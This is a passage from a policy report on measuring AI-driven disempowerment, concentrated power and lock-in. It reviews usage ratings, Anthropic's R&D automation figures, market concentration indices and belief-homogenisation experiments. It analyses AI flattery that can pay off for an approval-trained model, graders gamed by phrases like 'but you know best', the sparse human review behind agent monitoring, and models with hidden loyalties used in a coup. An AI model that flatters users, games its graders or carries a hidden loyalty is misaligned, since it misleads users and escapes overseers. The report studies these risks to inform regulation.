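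People choose which conversations to rate, and their reasons can change. Suppose users rate 1,000 conversations in a month, of which 600 are complaints about broken code and 20 show disempowerment potential, a rate of 2%. If a better model reduces the complaints to 200 and nothing else changes, the same 20 conversations are now among 600, and the rate rises to 3.3%. Sharma and colleagues raise this possibility. Users may also have become more willing to talk about personal troubles.

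A shift towards personal subjects can't explain the whole increase, because the rates also rose within the riskiest subjects. Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4 at about the time of the rise, but the increase continued over several months instead of jumping when the models came out. The trend gives reasonable grounds for collecting better data, but it is too early to say that AI was taking over more of people's judgement.

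Among the rated conversations, users gave a thumbs up more often than average to those with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment. Approval was also above average where users had visibly adopted false beliefs, but well below average where they had acted against their own values, often because they regretted it. User satisfaction would therefore be a bad proxy for human agency, at least where beliefs are distorted. Developers use ratings like these to train preference models, which score an assistant's possible answers during its training. In an experiment with 360 artificial prompts, using one of Anthropic's standard preference models to choose answers barely changed the share that were disempowering.

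### What transcripts leave out

Each transcript covers one conversation. If a user asks Claude about a different decision every morning for a year, the researchers see 365 ordinary requests for advice, because they didn't link one person's conversations together. They also can't see whether the user later checked the advice with a friend or ignored it.

Transcripts also don't show what people would have decided without the assistant. Someone who lets Claude settle a quarrel might otherwise have followed a worse adviser or acted in anger. To find out, researchers would have to randomly assign some people to use an assistant and others to go without. Sharma and colleagues call for trials of this kind.

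The gap is widest for institutions. The sample contains consumer use, and the scale rates help with technical or low-stakes tasks as "none". The definition also excludes most loss of skill. A person who forgets how to navigate by the stars but has satellite navigation hasn't lost any power in this sense, unless they needed the skill to see the world accurately or act on their values. That is sensible for an individual, but officials who could no longer assess a benefit claim without software might still have accurate beliefs and act on their own values, even though their ministry had become dependent on its supplier.

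Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that gradual disempowerment could happen with or without much situational disempowerment. They suggest one way the two might connect, which is that teams of people and AI systems could outcompete people working alone while producing work that doesn't reflect the values of anyone on the team. Low rates of situational disempowerment in private conversations are therefore weak evidence about whether people are losing influence over the economy or the state.

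### Figures on how much people delegate

Two other series come closer to describing institutions because they record how work gets done. Anthropic defines the measures and does the rating for both. The first, its Economic Index, sorts uses of Claude into automation, where the AI performs a task directly, and augmentation, where it works with a person. Axios' *Anthropic's "index" tracks AI economy* (2025) reported 43% automation and 57% augmentation in the first edition. Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, told Axios that the distinction between fully delegating a task and "batting the ball back and forth" was subtle.

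The automation share is also a poor guide to agency. A shopkeeper who has Claude translate a price list has automated a task and lost nothing that matters. But many of the severe cases in *Who's in Charge?* ran to dozens or hundreds of exchanges, with the user returning for instructions at every step, and these could easily count as augmentation. A fall in the automation share would therefore not show that people were keeping more control.

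In January 2026, a later edition added measures that included how much autonomy people gave Claude, which Anthropic (2026) produced by asking Claude questions about anonymised transcripts. The transcripts came from business software that connects to Anthropic's models as well as from the consumer product, so the measures could reveal something about workplaces. But coverage is uneven across countries. In Anthropic's earlier figures, people in Singapore used Claude 4.6 times as much as the size of the working-age population would predict, and people in Nigeria only 0.2 times as much.

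The second series, the R&D Automation Index, covers only Anthropic itself. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains that the company searched internal messages and documents to find out who was doing its AI research and development. It rated the work from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (AI works with no human in the loop), using a scale from the research organisation Epoch AI. At AL4, the AI "leads", meaning it can complete most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Claude led less than 1% of the work in February 2026 and 26% in August. It hadn't reached AL5 in any area that Anthropic measured.

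A change of that size in six months is striking, and the gradual disempowerment argument predicts this kind of change as a first stage. But a rising share may not mean that people do less. If a team completes 100 tasks and then adds 35 that Claude leads, Claude's share is 26% even though the people do as much as before. People may also keep full control over work they don't do themselves, as they can when they hire a builder.

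Anthropic's figures on supervision may be more informative. Mint reports that about 30,000 AI agents were doing research and engineering at any one time in August. One monitoring system checks each action before the agent takes it. Another examines agents' activity afterwards and flags about 100,000 transcripts a week, of which people review about 50, or roughly one in 2,000. The rest may be harmless, but the value of human supervision at AL4 depends on how well the automated filters select those 50.

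Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports the company's admission that the industry has no standard method for such measurements and that using AI systems to evaluate work done by AI is risky. Anthropic published these figures, and those in *Who's in Charge?*, although no law required it to, which counts against the idea that companies always hide data on how people use their products. However, the company chose what to measure and when to publish it.

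### What a sound measure of power needs

None of these records includes a definition of power. Oberman (2026), in *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel*, tries to define it for the simplest case, an AI that can only give advice. The person can always ignore the advice, but may gradually stop doing so. His example is a driver who begins by checking an assistant's directions, finds them usually right, and a year later can't reconstruct the route alone.

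He sets four requirements for a measure of power:

1. It must not depend on a guess about which goals people are likely to have.
2. It must capture the ability to change outcomes, and not the good luck of living where outcomes are good anyway.
3. It must have meaningful end points. The AI's power should be zero when its advice has no effect, and equal to that of an AI acting directly when the person always obeys.
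4. It must allow subtraction, so that one figure shows how much worse off the person now is than they could have been at the start.

The best-known measure in research on power-seeking AI fails the first two. POWER, which Alexander Turner and colleagues proposed in 2021, averages how well an agent could do from its present position across many possible goals. The result depends on how much weight each goal gets. It also doesn't distinguish control from luck, since a prisoner who received a fortune every day whatever he did could score highly while controlling nothing.

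Empowerment, in its technical sense, is the amount of information that an agent's actions can carry into the future. Someone who can choose among eight doors, each leading reliably to a different room, has three bits of empowerment, because three yes-or-no choices pick out one door in eight. Locking four of the doors leaves two bits. Empowerment can be calculated without guessing the person's goals and isn't affected by luck, but it fails the fourth requirement because the loss is one bit whether the locked rooms held everything the person wanted or nothing they wanted.

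Oberman measures a person's power by what they can still guarantee for themselves whatever the AI says. Suppose that someone chooses each day between a hard task worth 1 to them and an easy one worth 0, and always picks the hard one when alone. Let ε be the share of choices in which they simply follow the AI. If the AI might always recommend the easy task, the most they can guarantee is

guaranteed value = 1 − ε

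When a person follows the AI 30% of the time, the guarantee falls to 0.7. If the AI always recommends the hard task, the person's actual results stay at 1, but the guarantee is still 0.7 because they couldn't resist if the advice changed. Oberman takes this idea from the philosopher Philip Pettit, who holds that a person with a kind master is still unfree.

Reliance also changes over time in his model, according to

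ε(next) = (1 − δ) × ε + η × (1 − ε)

where δ is how fast reliance fades and η is how strongly a message builds it. Imagine an AI trained to win approval, and users who approve more of the same answer the more they rely on it. A flattering message loses 0.1 of approval today but raises reliance by 0.01, which then adds 0.01 of approval in every later round. With each round counting 5% less than the one before and no fading, the later gains in a 15-round session total 0.097, so flattery doesn't pay. In a 16-round session they total 0.102, and it does.

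The numbers are only illustrative, but they show how the same system can behave differently in a longer relationship. The higher approval that Sharma and colleagues found fits Oberman's assumption about users, but it doesn't prove that reliance was the reason. More importantly, the loss in his model happens as ε grows from one exchange to the next, and a sample of unlinked conversations can't show that growth.

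Usage records meet the first requirement reasonably well. Counting who led a task requires no assumption about anyone's goals. Sharma and colleagues try to judge people by their own values, though Claude has to infer those values from the conversation.

They do much worse on the second. Someone who believes whatever Claude tells them, and happens to hear only the truth, would get the best possible rating on distorted beliefs. In Oberman's terms, this person has a kind adviser and a weak guarantee. The separate rating for dependence might identify such people, but only if their dependence shows in what they write.

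Transcripts fall short of the third requirement because they can look equally worrying whether the user follows the advice or deletes it. The R&D index has clear end points, but they describe who does the work rather than who controls it. Managers might be able to stop an AI system operating at AL5 at any moment, and a system at AL3 could steer managers who no longer understood their choices. The records fail the fourth requirement altogether, because they contain no baseline for what people could achieve without AI.

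Oberman's measure is clearly defined, but nobody could calculate it for a real person without knowing what that person wants, what they could do alone and the worst advice they might get. It also leaves out people who use advice to form a better plan of their own, and the decline of unused skills. His guarantee covers one person and one adviser. He leaves open whether a limit on influence would hold for a whole society, where the people enforcing it also rely on AI.

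### What a regulator could do with the data now

A regulator could ask every large provider of AI assistants for the same kind of ratings that Sharma and colleagues produced. Sharma and colleagues have published their prompts and scales so that others can repeat the work on different products. Three changes would make the results more useful: sampling conversations at random at fixed intervals instead of using those that users chose to rate, using the same rating model for all companies, and linking each user's conversations under strict privacy rules. The European Commission can already request information from developers of the most capable models.

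These ratings are a fair measure of people's dependence on an assistant in their private lives, but a poor measure of influence over institutions. A regulator that published them as an index of human agency would overstate what they measure. The R&D index is a reasonable measure of how far a company has automated its research, which matters in its own right, but it doesn't measure who controls the results.

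Companies could easily game both measures if they continued to rate themselves. In the experiment with artificial prompts, the AI grader sometimes judged identical advice differently because one answer included a phrase such as "but you know best". A developer could train its model to add that phrase and improve its score without changing anyone's behaviour. A company could also raise or lower its R&D figure by changing what it counts as one task. Outsiders should therefore re-rate a random sample of the records. This may soon be possible at Anthropic, which plans to give outside evaluators access comparable to its own employees', according to Ghaffary in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*.

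The best feature of these data is that most of the figures can be traced to a particular company's decisions. A provider can change how its assistant responds to someone who asks it to run their life, and a company decides how much research to delegate to AI. The figures on vulnerability are an exception, since a recession could raise them at every company at once.

No one has yet defended a level that should trigger action, so it is unclear whether 0.076% of conversations is a lot. A regulator could at first avoid the question by responding mildly to changes in the rate, for example by requiring an outside review if the severe rate doubled between comparable samples. The review would do little harm if it found only that the product's users had changed. For AI research, AL5 would make a better trigger than any percentage because it is already clearly defined in words. A law could require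 a company to notify the government before it let AI work at that level in any area.

For a ministry or a bank, the most useful records are its own. It could have staff decide a random sample of cases each month without AI, and compare the results with those of similar cases decided with it. The unaided cases would supply the missing baseline. If unaided decisions got worse from year to year, managers would know the institution was losing the ability to work without its supplier, even if its overall results were still improving. Staff might take extra care over the unaided cases, so the comparison would probably understate the loss.

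## Market and economic statistics as measures of concentrated power

The measures of AI use described above are new, and the companies still rate themselves. Economists have measured market concentration since the 1940s, and American courts accept one of their indices as evidence. Concentration of power therefore seems the most likely of the structural risks to have a usable measure already.

### From market shares to a legal presumption

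The Herfindahl-Hirschman Index is the sum of the squared market shares, in per cent, of all the firms in a market. If four firms have 40%, 30%, 20% and 10%, the index is

40² + 30² + 20² + 10² = 3,000

A monopoly scores 10,000, and a market of many tiny firms scores close to zero. Squaring the shares gives large firms extra weight, so the firm with 40% adds sixteen times as much to the index as the firm with 10%. Dividing 10,000 by the index gives the number of equal-sized firms that would produce the same score, about 3.3 in this example.

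If the two smallest firms merge, the index rises by 400, from 3,000 to 3,400. The increase always equals twice the product of the merging firms' shares, here 2 × 20 × 10.

Under *Guideline 1* of their joint 2023 merger guidelines, the Department of Justice and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) presume that a merger is illegal if it leaves the index above 1,800 and raises it by more than 100 points. They presume the same if the merged firm has more than 30% of the market and the index rises by more than 100. The merger in the example easily meets the first test and just misses the second, because the merged firm's share is exactly 30%. The companies can rebut the presumption, but the further the figures exceed the thresholds, the stronger their evidence has to be.

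The agencies set the threshold at 1,800 in 1982, raised it to 2,500 in 2010, and returned it to 1,800 in 2023 because they thought the lower figure better reflected the law and the risks. *The Structural Presumption* (Wohlleben, 2025) describes considerable controversy over the lower threshold, but reports that the FTC's Trump-appointed chair, Andrew Ferguson, kept the guidelines for stability. Mondaq's *Antitrust Agency Insights* (2026), a review of the third quarter of 2026, still treats them as current. So a numerical trigger for a structural condition can work for decades while experts disagree about where to set it.

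However, the presumption covers only mergers. A company that grew to 80% of a market by selling a better product would push the index above 6,400 without triggering the presumption. American law has other rules against monopolies, but a high share is not an offence in itself under those rules, and a court has to examine how the company behaved.

### How the market definition changes the answer

Anyone who applies the index to AI must first define the market, and the table shows how much the result depends on that definition. Some entries are minimums because the sources give only the largest market shares.

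| What counts as the market | Date | Index |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power used by five leading developers | December 2025 | about 2,220 |
| All AI computing power in operation, by user | December 2025 | at least 325 |
| All AI computing power, by owner | December 2025 | at least 1,150 |
| Cloud infrastructure services | 2025 | 1,410 |
| Running language models for customers | Early 2026 | 2,086 |
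| Model use through OpenRouter | July 2026 | 1,149 |
| Web visits to seven chatbots | October 2026 | at least 3,950 |
| Frontier models released, by developer | 2025 | about 490 |
| Frontier models released, by country | 2025 | at least 4,000 |

The first two rows use the same estimates of use. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) measures computing power in units equal to one Nvidia H100 chip. It puts OpenAI at 1.74 million units, Google DeepMind at 1.58 million, Anthropic at 1.19 million, Meta's AI lab at 1.00 million and SpaceXAI at 0.62 million. A market made up of only these five firms counts as highly concentrated, but so would any market of five firms, because the lowest score it could have is 2,000.

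Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) roughly estimates that 16 million units were operating worldwide. OpenAI has 11% of that total, and the five developers together add only about 325 points. Much of the rest probably runs smaller developers' models or the systems that choose what people see on social media.

The five-firm market makes sense for someone worried about which company will build the most capable model, but ownership of computing power matters more for someone worried about who could cut off a hospital or a ministry. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026), Google owns about a quarter of the world's AI computing power. Epoch AI calculates that the five largest American owners (Google, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) held 71% at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little and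 rent from these companies and others.

Renting can also shift power between firms without a merger. In 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent an entire data centre of about 300,000 units from its competitor xAI, now SpaceXAI. If everything else stayed as it was in December 2025, that contract would raise the five-firm index by about 140 points, which would count as a significant increase in a merger. The contract would not change the index by owner.

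The figures for use differ even more. Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, calculates a concentration index of 1,149 using data from OpenRouter, a service that gives customers access to many companies' models. The largest provider there has a 19% share. Momentic's *Top AI Chatbots by Market Share November 2026* (2026) cites estimates that ChatGPT receives 56.6% of web visits, Gemini 24.7% and Claude 11.7%. OpenRouter's customers are clearly not typical of people who open a chatbot in a browser, since Chinese models that anyone can download account for about 66% of its activity. Web visits are also a crude measure of use because a visit can last seconds or hours.

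Market shares also change quickly. Similarweb's *AI Search Stats 2026* (2026) reports that ChatGPT's share of visits fell from about 76% in June 2025 to about 53% in May 2026, while Gemini's rose from under 9% to 27% or 28%. In the market for running models for customers, *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (2026) finds that the index fell from 4,558 in early 2023 to 2,086 three years later. It calls this market "moderately concentrated", which is correct under the 2010 guidelines, but the market is still highly concentrated under the threshold now in force.

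Revenue is just as unstable. Epoch AI reports that Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026. An index based on the previous year's accounts would have been badly out of date by the end of that quarter.

The last two rows cover the same 164 models, all released in 2025. Akimitsu gets an index of about 490 when grouping them by developer. When they are grouped by country, China's 48% and America's 41% alone bring the index to at least 4,000. Someone who fears a dominant company and someone who fears two dominant states could both cite these models as support.

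### Suppliers that nobody can replace

Akimitsu thinks people debating the power of AI companies are looking for concentration in the wrong place. Three firms make all the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need, which gives that market a concentration index of 4,174. TSMC does about 90% of the advanced packaging that joins memory and processors, for an index of 8,100. Only ASML makes the machines that print the most advanced chips. China produces about 99% of the world's primary gallium, a metal used in electronics.

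The main danger from such suppliers is that they can cut off supply, rather than raise prices. If an input makes up a share θ of a product's cost, a 1% rise in its price raises the cost by about θ%. If gallium were a thousandth of the cost of a chip, doubling its price would add about 0.1%, which the buyer would hardly notice, but the chip could not be made without gallium. Price statistics can therefore look normal while a supplier has enormous leverage. China began requiring export licences for gallium in 2023 and banned exports to the United States in 2024.

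Akimitsu concludes that antitrust authorities can't reach these layers because they are in foreign or state hands. This seems right for gallium but too strong for ASML, a Dutch company subject to European competition law. The more basic problem for the authorities is that there is no merger to review. A high index score can also overstate political power. ASML scores the maximum of 10,000, but the Dutch government limits which countries it can sell to.

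Economists have warned for years against inferring power directly from concentration. Akimitsu cites Carl Shapiro's point that a concentration index can rise because efficient firms win customers, and recent work finding that American concentration rose nationally while it fell locally. He replies that his layers avoid the dispute about market boundaries, since a chipmaker can't substitute another step for lithography. This is a good reply for lithography, but it works less well for model use, where customers can switch and the boundaries are disputed.

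### How easily rivals catch up

A market with few firms may still be competitive if a leader can't stay ahead, and economists call such a market contestable. Epoch AI's capabilities index, which combines results from many benchmarks, can be used to measure how often the lead passes from one developer to another. GPT-4 had no clear equal for about a year after its release in March 2023, and since then OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have each led on major benchmarks. Frequent changes of leader are good evidence against a permanent monopoly, but the same three companies could keep exchanging the lead for years while no other developer comes close.

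The second measure is how long open-weight models, which anyone can download, take to match the best closed ones. In October 2025 Epoch AI estimated an average lag of about three months on its index. A year earlier, using other methods, it had estimated about a year. Neither estimate covers the models of 2026. A short lag means a company can't keep an ability to itself for long, but the lag will stay short only if a few developers keep publishing their weights. People also need computing power to run the models they download, and the trend in computing power may favour the leading companies.

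Epoch AI illustrates that trend with a deliberately naive calculation. Suppose OpenAI and Anthropic together use 20% of the world's AI computing power and quadruple their use every year, while the world total, including theirs, triples. Their share would reach about 40% in two and a half years and about 80% in five. If they were equal in size, their contribution to the concentration index would rise from 200 to 3,200. An authority that looked only at today's figure would see no cause for concern. Epoch AI doubts that such growth can last without a huge expansion of the economy, so the calculation can't serve as a forecast, but it is a reason to publish the figures every quarter.

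### Scoring banks for the damage they could do

Banking regulators impose duties based on a structural condition, without waiting for a merger. After the 2008 financial crisis, the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, which sets standards for regulators worldwide, began scoring large banks on how much their failure would damage the financial system. The score doesn't estimate how likely a bank is to fail, which would be much harder.

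It has five categories, each worth 20%: size, links with other financial institutions, how hard the bank's services would be to replace, complexity, and activity across borders. For each indicator, regulators divide the bank's figure by the total for a sample of the world's largest banks and multiply by 10,000. A bank with 3% of the sample's total for size, 2% for links, 4% for services that are hard to replace, 1% for complexity and 2% for activity across borders would score

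(300 + 200 + 400 + 100 + 200) / 5 = 240

Banks that score 130 or more must have extra shareholders' capital. The requirement is 1% of a bank's assets, weighted by risk, for scores from 130 to 229 and 1.5% for scores from 230 to 329, and it continues to rise in steps. With €500 billion of risk-weighted assets, the bank in the example would need an extra €7.5 billion. Supervisors may override a score with their own judgement, though the Committee expects them to do so rarely.

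This is the closest existing precedent for a duty based on structural risk. Nobody has to show that the bank did anything wrong or agree on the probability of a crisis. The indicators are rough, and the Committee gave the categories equal weights, largely because there was no accepted way to choose better ones.

The main criticism is that banks can temporarily lower their scores. Most indicators have relied on year-end balance sheets, so a bank near a threshold can shrink some activities in December and rebuild them in January. Researchers at central banks have found such dips, and in 2024 the Committee proposed using full-year averages instead. Another weakness is that the score is relative. If every bank doubled in size, all the scores would stay the same while the danger grew. An AI version that used only shares would also fail to capture growth across the whole industry, and the computing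 power of the leading developers has been growing severalfold each year.

A regulator could copy much of the method for the danger that a supplier might fail. It could measure size by computing power used, and difficulty of replacement by the time a customer would need to move to another model. For links between companies, it could start with *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (Cen, Gailmard and colleagues, 2026), which used a language model to extract relationships such as supply, investment and ownership from more than 13,000 public documents, and found about 9,700 organisations. The paper's data can reveal circular investment, in which one company invests in a second, which invests in a third, which invests in the first.

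But their concentration index counts relationships, not money, so a small contract may weigh as much as a large one. Coverage is best around the 36 model developers with which they began their search, and they can't see private deals. A regulator would need compulsory reports like those banks already provide. Epoch AI's estimate for Google DeepMind runs from 1.0 to 2.5 million units. With the other four developers at their central estimates, its share of the five-firm total could be from 18% to 36%, which is too wide a range to assign a company fairly to a band of duties.

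It is less clear what the duty should be. A bank's extra capital absorbs losses, but the harm from concentrated power may come from a company that is doing extremely well, and no reserve can absorb an abuse of power. The nearest equivalents are probably duties that keep others able to resist, such as making it easy for customers to leave, disclosing large government contracts or giving independent auditors access. These duties cost little, so they could start at low scores, with stronger limits reserved for the highest scores.

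### Wages and taxes as signs of dependence

The argument for gradual disempowerment is about dependence on people. One rough sign of that dependence in national accounts is the labour share, the part of national income that goes to workers as wages and benefits. This share should eventually fall if firms need people less. In American business it fell from over 60% around 2000 to the mid-50s by 2025, according to official figures.

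Most of that fall came before ChatGPT existed, which shows how hard it is to separate AI's effect from other causes. Economists have blamed trade, weaker unions, older kinds of automation and the growing power of large firms. Akimitsu cites work by Autor and colleagues that links the decline to very profitable "superstar" companies gaining business from others. He also cites Barkai, who found that the shares of labour and capital both fell while pure profits rose. That pattern suggests that firms were raising prices further above their costs, rather than simply replacing workers with machines.

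The labour share also moves slowly because it averages the whole economy. An industry might produce 4% of national income and pay 70% of that to its workers. If AI let it halve its wage bill without producing any less, the national labour share would fall by 1.4 percentage points, about as much as a recession or recovery can move it. The change would be smaller if the dismissed workers found other jobs, so even an upheaval in one industry could be hard to distinguish from ordinary fluctuations.

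Even a precise labour share would be an imperfect measure of influence, because it counts the pay of chief executives and star engineers as labour income. If a thousand AI researchers replaced a hundred thousand clerks for the same total pay, the labour share would not change, but far fewer people could exert pressure by striking. A firm's wage bill as a share of the value it adds, published alongside its number of employees, would show this better, and the firm could be held accountable for it.

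The tax base shows how far governments depend on people. In rich countries, roughly half of tax revenue comes from personal income tax and social security contributions, most of it from work. A government that lost this revenue could replace it by taxing profits. Its budget would look healthy, but it would then depend on a few companies instead of millions of workers, much as a rentier state depends on oil.

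Ireland gives an idea of how this might look. In recent years ten companies have paid more than half of its corporation tax, which brings in roughly a quarter of all its tax revenue. Ireland remains a stable democracy, so citizens don't automatically lose their influence when a state depends on a few companies for revenue. The share of revenue that comes from the ten largest payers would be a simple indicator, since any tax office could publish it. It would respond faster than the labour share and be hard to game without moving real profits. It would still need interpretation, because multinational companies shift profits between countries for reasons unrelated to AI.

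### When market share and political power part company

Economic and political power often reinforce each other. Akimitsu cites the economist Luigi Zingales, who argues that market power gives a firm the means and the motive to seek political power. But a firm can have one without the other. A company might dominate the market for AI tutoring and have little say in government. A small contractor with 2% of the market might run the software that assigns orders to an army.

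Spending on lobbying is one of the few direct measures of corporate influence, and American law requires firms to report it. However, it measures effort rather than success, and a company whose views the president already shares may not need to spend much.

Indices of democracy are meant to measure political power directly. The V-Dem project, based in Sweden, asks thousands of experts questions such as whether courts can restrain the government, and combines their answers statistically. Freedom House, an American organisation, scores countries from 0 to 100. These indices are evidence that people can measure something as complicated as democracy well enough to compare countries. But they rely on judgement, and the people making the judgements may share the same optimism or pessimism. The political scientists Andrew Little and Anne Meng found little evidence of a worldwide decline in more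 objective indicators, such as how often governments lose elections, during years when expert ratings were falling.

Annual indices of political freedom are also slow. Freedom House downgraded Hungary from "free" to "partly free" in 2019, nine years after Viktor Orbán returned to power, though its score had been falling before then. An annual index can track a gradual decline like this, but it would give no useful warning of a seizure of power that took a weekend.

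The gap between a company's best internal model and its best public one is a closer measure of the danger. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and released it the following March. For about seven months, all usage figures for its products covered weaker systems than the one its employees had. This lag adds to the lag between public and open models. If open models are three months behind the best public model, and a company's internal model is six months ahead of that public model, outsiders using open models are nine months behind the company.

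A regulator could ask companies to report this gap confidentially, but a long gap would be hard to interpret because companies need time to test a model and a safety policy may require them to hold back a dangerous one. Holding it back protects the public from misuse but also leaves very few people with access to a powerful system. A sensible rule would therefore cover who can use the model during the gap and who can see how they use it. California's requirement that developers report on risks from internal use is a start, although it concerns catastrophes more than concentrated power.

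Several of the routes to a coup that Davidson and colleagues describe would not change any of these statistics beforehand. An engineer could hide a loyalty to one person in a model that many companies already use, without affecting any market share. A head of government could replace reluctant officers with obedient AI systems bought from four competing suppliers. If those suppliers were equal in size, the concentration index for military AI would be 2,500, the lowest possible for a four-firm market. A few executives could plan in secret with an internal model that was not for sale and did not appear on any benchmark. Wages, tax receipts and democracy scores would change only after the coup had succeeded.

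On all these routes, fewer people would have to cooperate. An inspector could count how many people in a company can use its most capable model without anyone monitoring them, or how many officers must separately approve an order before an armed system carries it out. Such counts are specific and easy to attribute, and a parliament could set a minimum without any theory of the economy. But they could be misleading, since five officers who all owe their jobs to the same person are hardly five independent checks. An inspector would also have to look at who appointed the officers and, to find a hidden loyalty, examine the model itself.

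## Experiments and simulations of lock-in and manipulation

Lock-in concerns what people could still change later, so no statistic about the present, such as market shares or tax receipts, measures it directly.

Measures based on the past have the same limit. *Inferring Stochastic Dynamics Reveals Atypicality and Irreversibility in Social Change* (2026) scores a series of changes by how much more probable the series is in its actual order than in reverse. If the actual order is eight times as probable, the score is the natural logarithm of 8, about 2.1. A high score means that change has run mostly in one direction, but a new law could still reverse it.

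Researchers can instead look for signs that may accompany lock-in, such as opinions becoming less diverse, a process starting to reinforce itself, or a change becoming hard to undo. Any of these signs can be misleading. For example, almost everyone now accepts that smoking causes cancer, but they agree because of the evidence, and better evidence could still change their minds.

### A loop between models and their users

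Qiu, He and colleagues (2025), in *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, studied a loop in which a language model learns opinions from people, repeats them to its users, and then learns from those users again. Both developers and users count the same evidence twice, because developers treat users' opinions as independent evidence after the model has influenced them, while users treat the model as an independent adviser when it is partly repeating what they told it. Lock-in here means that one belief becomes and stays dominant, so the term does not cover ownership or political power.

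In the formal version, each person repeatedly measures an unknown quantity, with random errors, and combines the results with an AI system's advice. People never talk to each other. Let λ1 be the weight that the AI gives each person's opinion and λ2 the weight that each person gives the AI's, where 1 means as much as one's own. With N participants, including the AI, the group settles confidently on a wrong answer if

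(N − 1) × λ1 × λ2 > 1

The left side is the factor by which the weight of old evidence is multiplied each time it passes from the people to the AI and back. With 100 people and both weights at 0.2, the factor is 4, so after five round trips the earliest measurements count 1,024 times over. New measurements arrive at a steady rate, which is too slow to offset this growth. If both weights are 0.05, the factor is 0.25, so the repeated evidence fades and everyone eventually finds the truth.

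Qiu and colleagues point out that people usually give each opinion less weight as a group grows, so the condition may be harder to meet with millions of users than it looks. The group can also get stuck on a belief that is only slightly wrong. If 100 people make independent errors of about 10 points, the group would typically get stuck only a point or so from the truth. The loop is more dangerous when people share an early mistake, because averaging doesn't remove it.

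The researchers also simulated the loop with 100 artificial people, each played by the small model GPT-4.1 Nano. Another copy of the model acted as an authority that read everyone's opinions and announced a summary. The simulated people discussed four topics from Reddit, including whether population decline is good for future generations. On every topic, the group ended up close to one end of the opinion scale.

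That result is weak evidence about real people. The instructions specified how far the simulated people should trust the authority, and they received no new evidence to argue with. A hundred copies of one model are also less varied than a hundred people. *Belief Coevolution in a Social Network* (2026) found that mixing different models changed a population's beliefs far more than giving the models different social roles.

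The test on real data used WildChat, a collection of 837,989 conversations that 167,062 people had with ChatGPT models through a third-party website over a year. Qiu and colleagues extracted short concepts from the messages and arranged them in a tree, with related concepts on nearby branches. Their diversity score is 1 if the concepts being scored are all unrelated and 0 if they are identical. In a tree of a million concepts, the score would be 0.5 if the smallest branch containing any two of the scored concepts always held 1,000 concepts.

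The main analysis covered concepts related to morality, politics or religion. Over the year, the diversity of these concepts fell in messages to GPT-4 but rose in messages to GPT-3.5 Turbo. The trend turned downwards at each of the three dates when the website switched to a newer version of a model. When the researchers followed heavy users individually and controlled for other differences, all six diversity measures pointed downwards after a switch, but only two of the results were statistically significant. Qiu and colleagues describe this as early-stage evidence.

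A bigger problem is that the score counts subjects rather than opinions. Two people on opposite sides of the abortion debate would mention many of the same concepts, so they would look alike. A new version also differs from the old one in its abilities and manner, so a change that appears at the switch may not have been caused by learning from users.

Later work supports parts of the hypothesis. In a mathematical model of writing style, *Linguistic Monoculture in LLM-Assisted Language Use* (2026) finds that diversity falls most when everyone shares one AI model that keeps learning from their writing, and least when models are personalised. But Qiu and colleagues think personalisation would replace one large echo chamber with many small ones. Both could be right, because a population can stay diverse while each person in it stops changing their views, which a diversity score would not detect.

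Self-reinforcing feedback doesn't require retraining. *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (2026) isolates a loop in which AI agents' accumulated recommendations influence their later choices while the models stay the same. A regulator who monitored only how companies retrain their models would miss this loop.

### Whether AI makes people more alike

Controlled experiments avoid the problem of working out what caused a trend. *AI and Its Impact on Creativity and Diversity* (2026) pooled earlier datasets and found that ideas from GPT-3 and GPT-4 were more alike than people's ideas in every comparison, though the difference ranged from small to very large. But most people don't submit AI output unchanged, so what they write with AI's help matters more.

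Jo and Raghavan (2026), in *Incentives Shape How Humans Co-Create with Generative AI*, ran two randomised trials, one with 200 people writing short stories and one with 400 writing sales pitches for a camera. Some people wrote alone and others had an AI assistant. Within each group, half could earn a bonus for originality and half for technical quality. The assistant's full drafts were very similar to one another, and its stories often began with "I woke up". People's editing restored much of the diversity, but the finished texts were still more alike than those of people who wrote alone.

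The originality bonus made AI users' pitches more diverse. It had a similar effect on the stories, but that trial was smaller and the result wasn't statistically significant. People with more experience of AI relied more on its suggestions and produced texts that were more alike, which suggests that the problem won't disappear with practice.

Some experiments have found the opposite effect. *Looking for Something Weird to Happen* (2026) describes a study by Shiiku and colleagues in which 879 people and an AI model created stories in networks. Networks made up only of AI started out creative but lost diversity, while mixed networks kept the most diversity. Ashkinaze and colleagues found that seeing AI-generated ideas made people's own ideas differ more from one another. *Partnering with Generative AI* (2025) found that people's ideas became more varied when the AI asked them questions, but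 could become narrower when it made suggestions.

These studies mostly concern stories and products. More similar camera advertisements would probably do society little harm, but political and moral opinions matter more. *Reactive Writers* (2026) cites experiments in which biased writing assistants changed people's later attitudes as well as their texts. In *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs* (2025), people switched to the AI's side in 21% of cases and became more confident in 28.7% after it agreed with them. Switching isn't necessarily bad, since some of the tasks involved checking facts.

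Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups*, show why similarity alone is a poor measure of influence. Over 40 rounds, randomly paired participants described the same abstract shape and saw their partner's description. The researchers varied the share of participants that were AI agents and measured how similar the final descriptions were. Human-only groups scored 0.695 for similarity.

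When one participant in eight was an AI agent, similarity rose by 8%, and the agents mostly adapted to the people. When agents made up a third of the group, similarity fell by 23%, yet they supplied about 61% of the words in the final shared vocabulary. When agents made up three quarters of the group, the similarity score recovered to 0.725, but the people had adapted to the agents. Groups led by people used comparisons such as "rabbit", while groups led by agents used words such as "triangle".

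Two groups can agree about equally strongly when people set the conventions in one and AI agents set them in the other. A regulator would need to know who adopted whose conventions, as well as how similar everyone became. The experiment involved only one shape, with nothing important at stake, and did not test whether people would return to their own conventions once the agents were removed.

### What it would cost to go back

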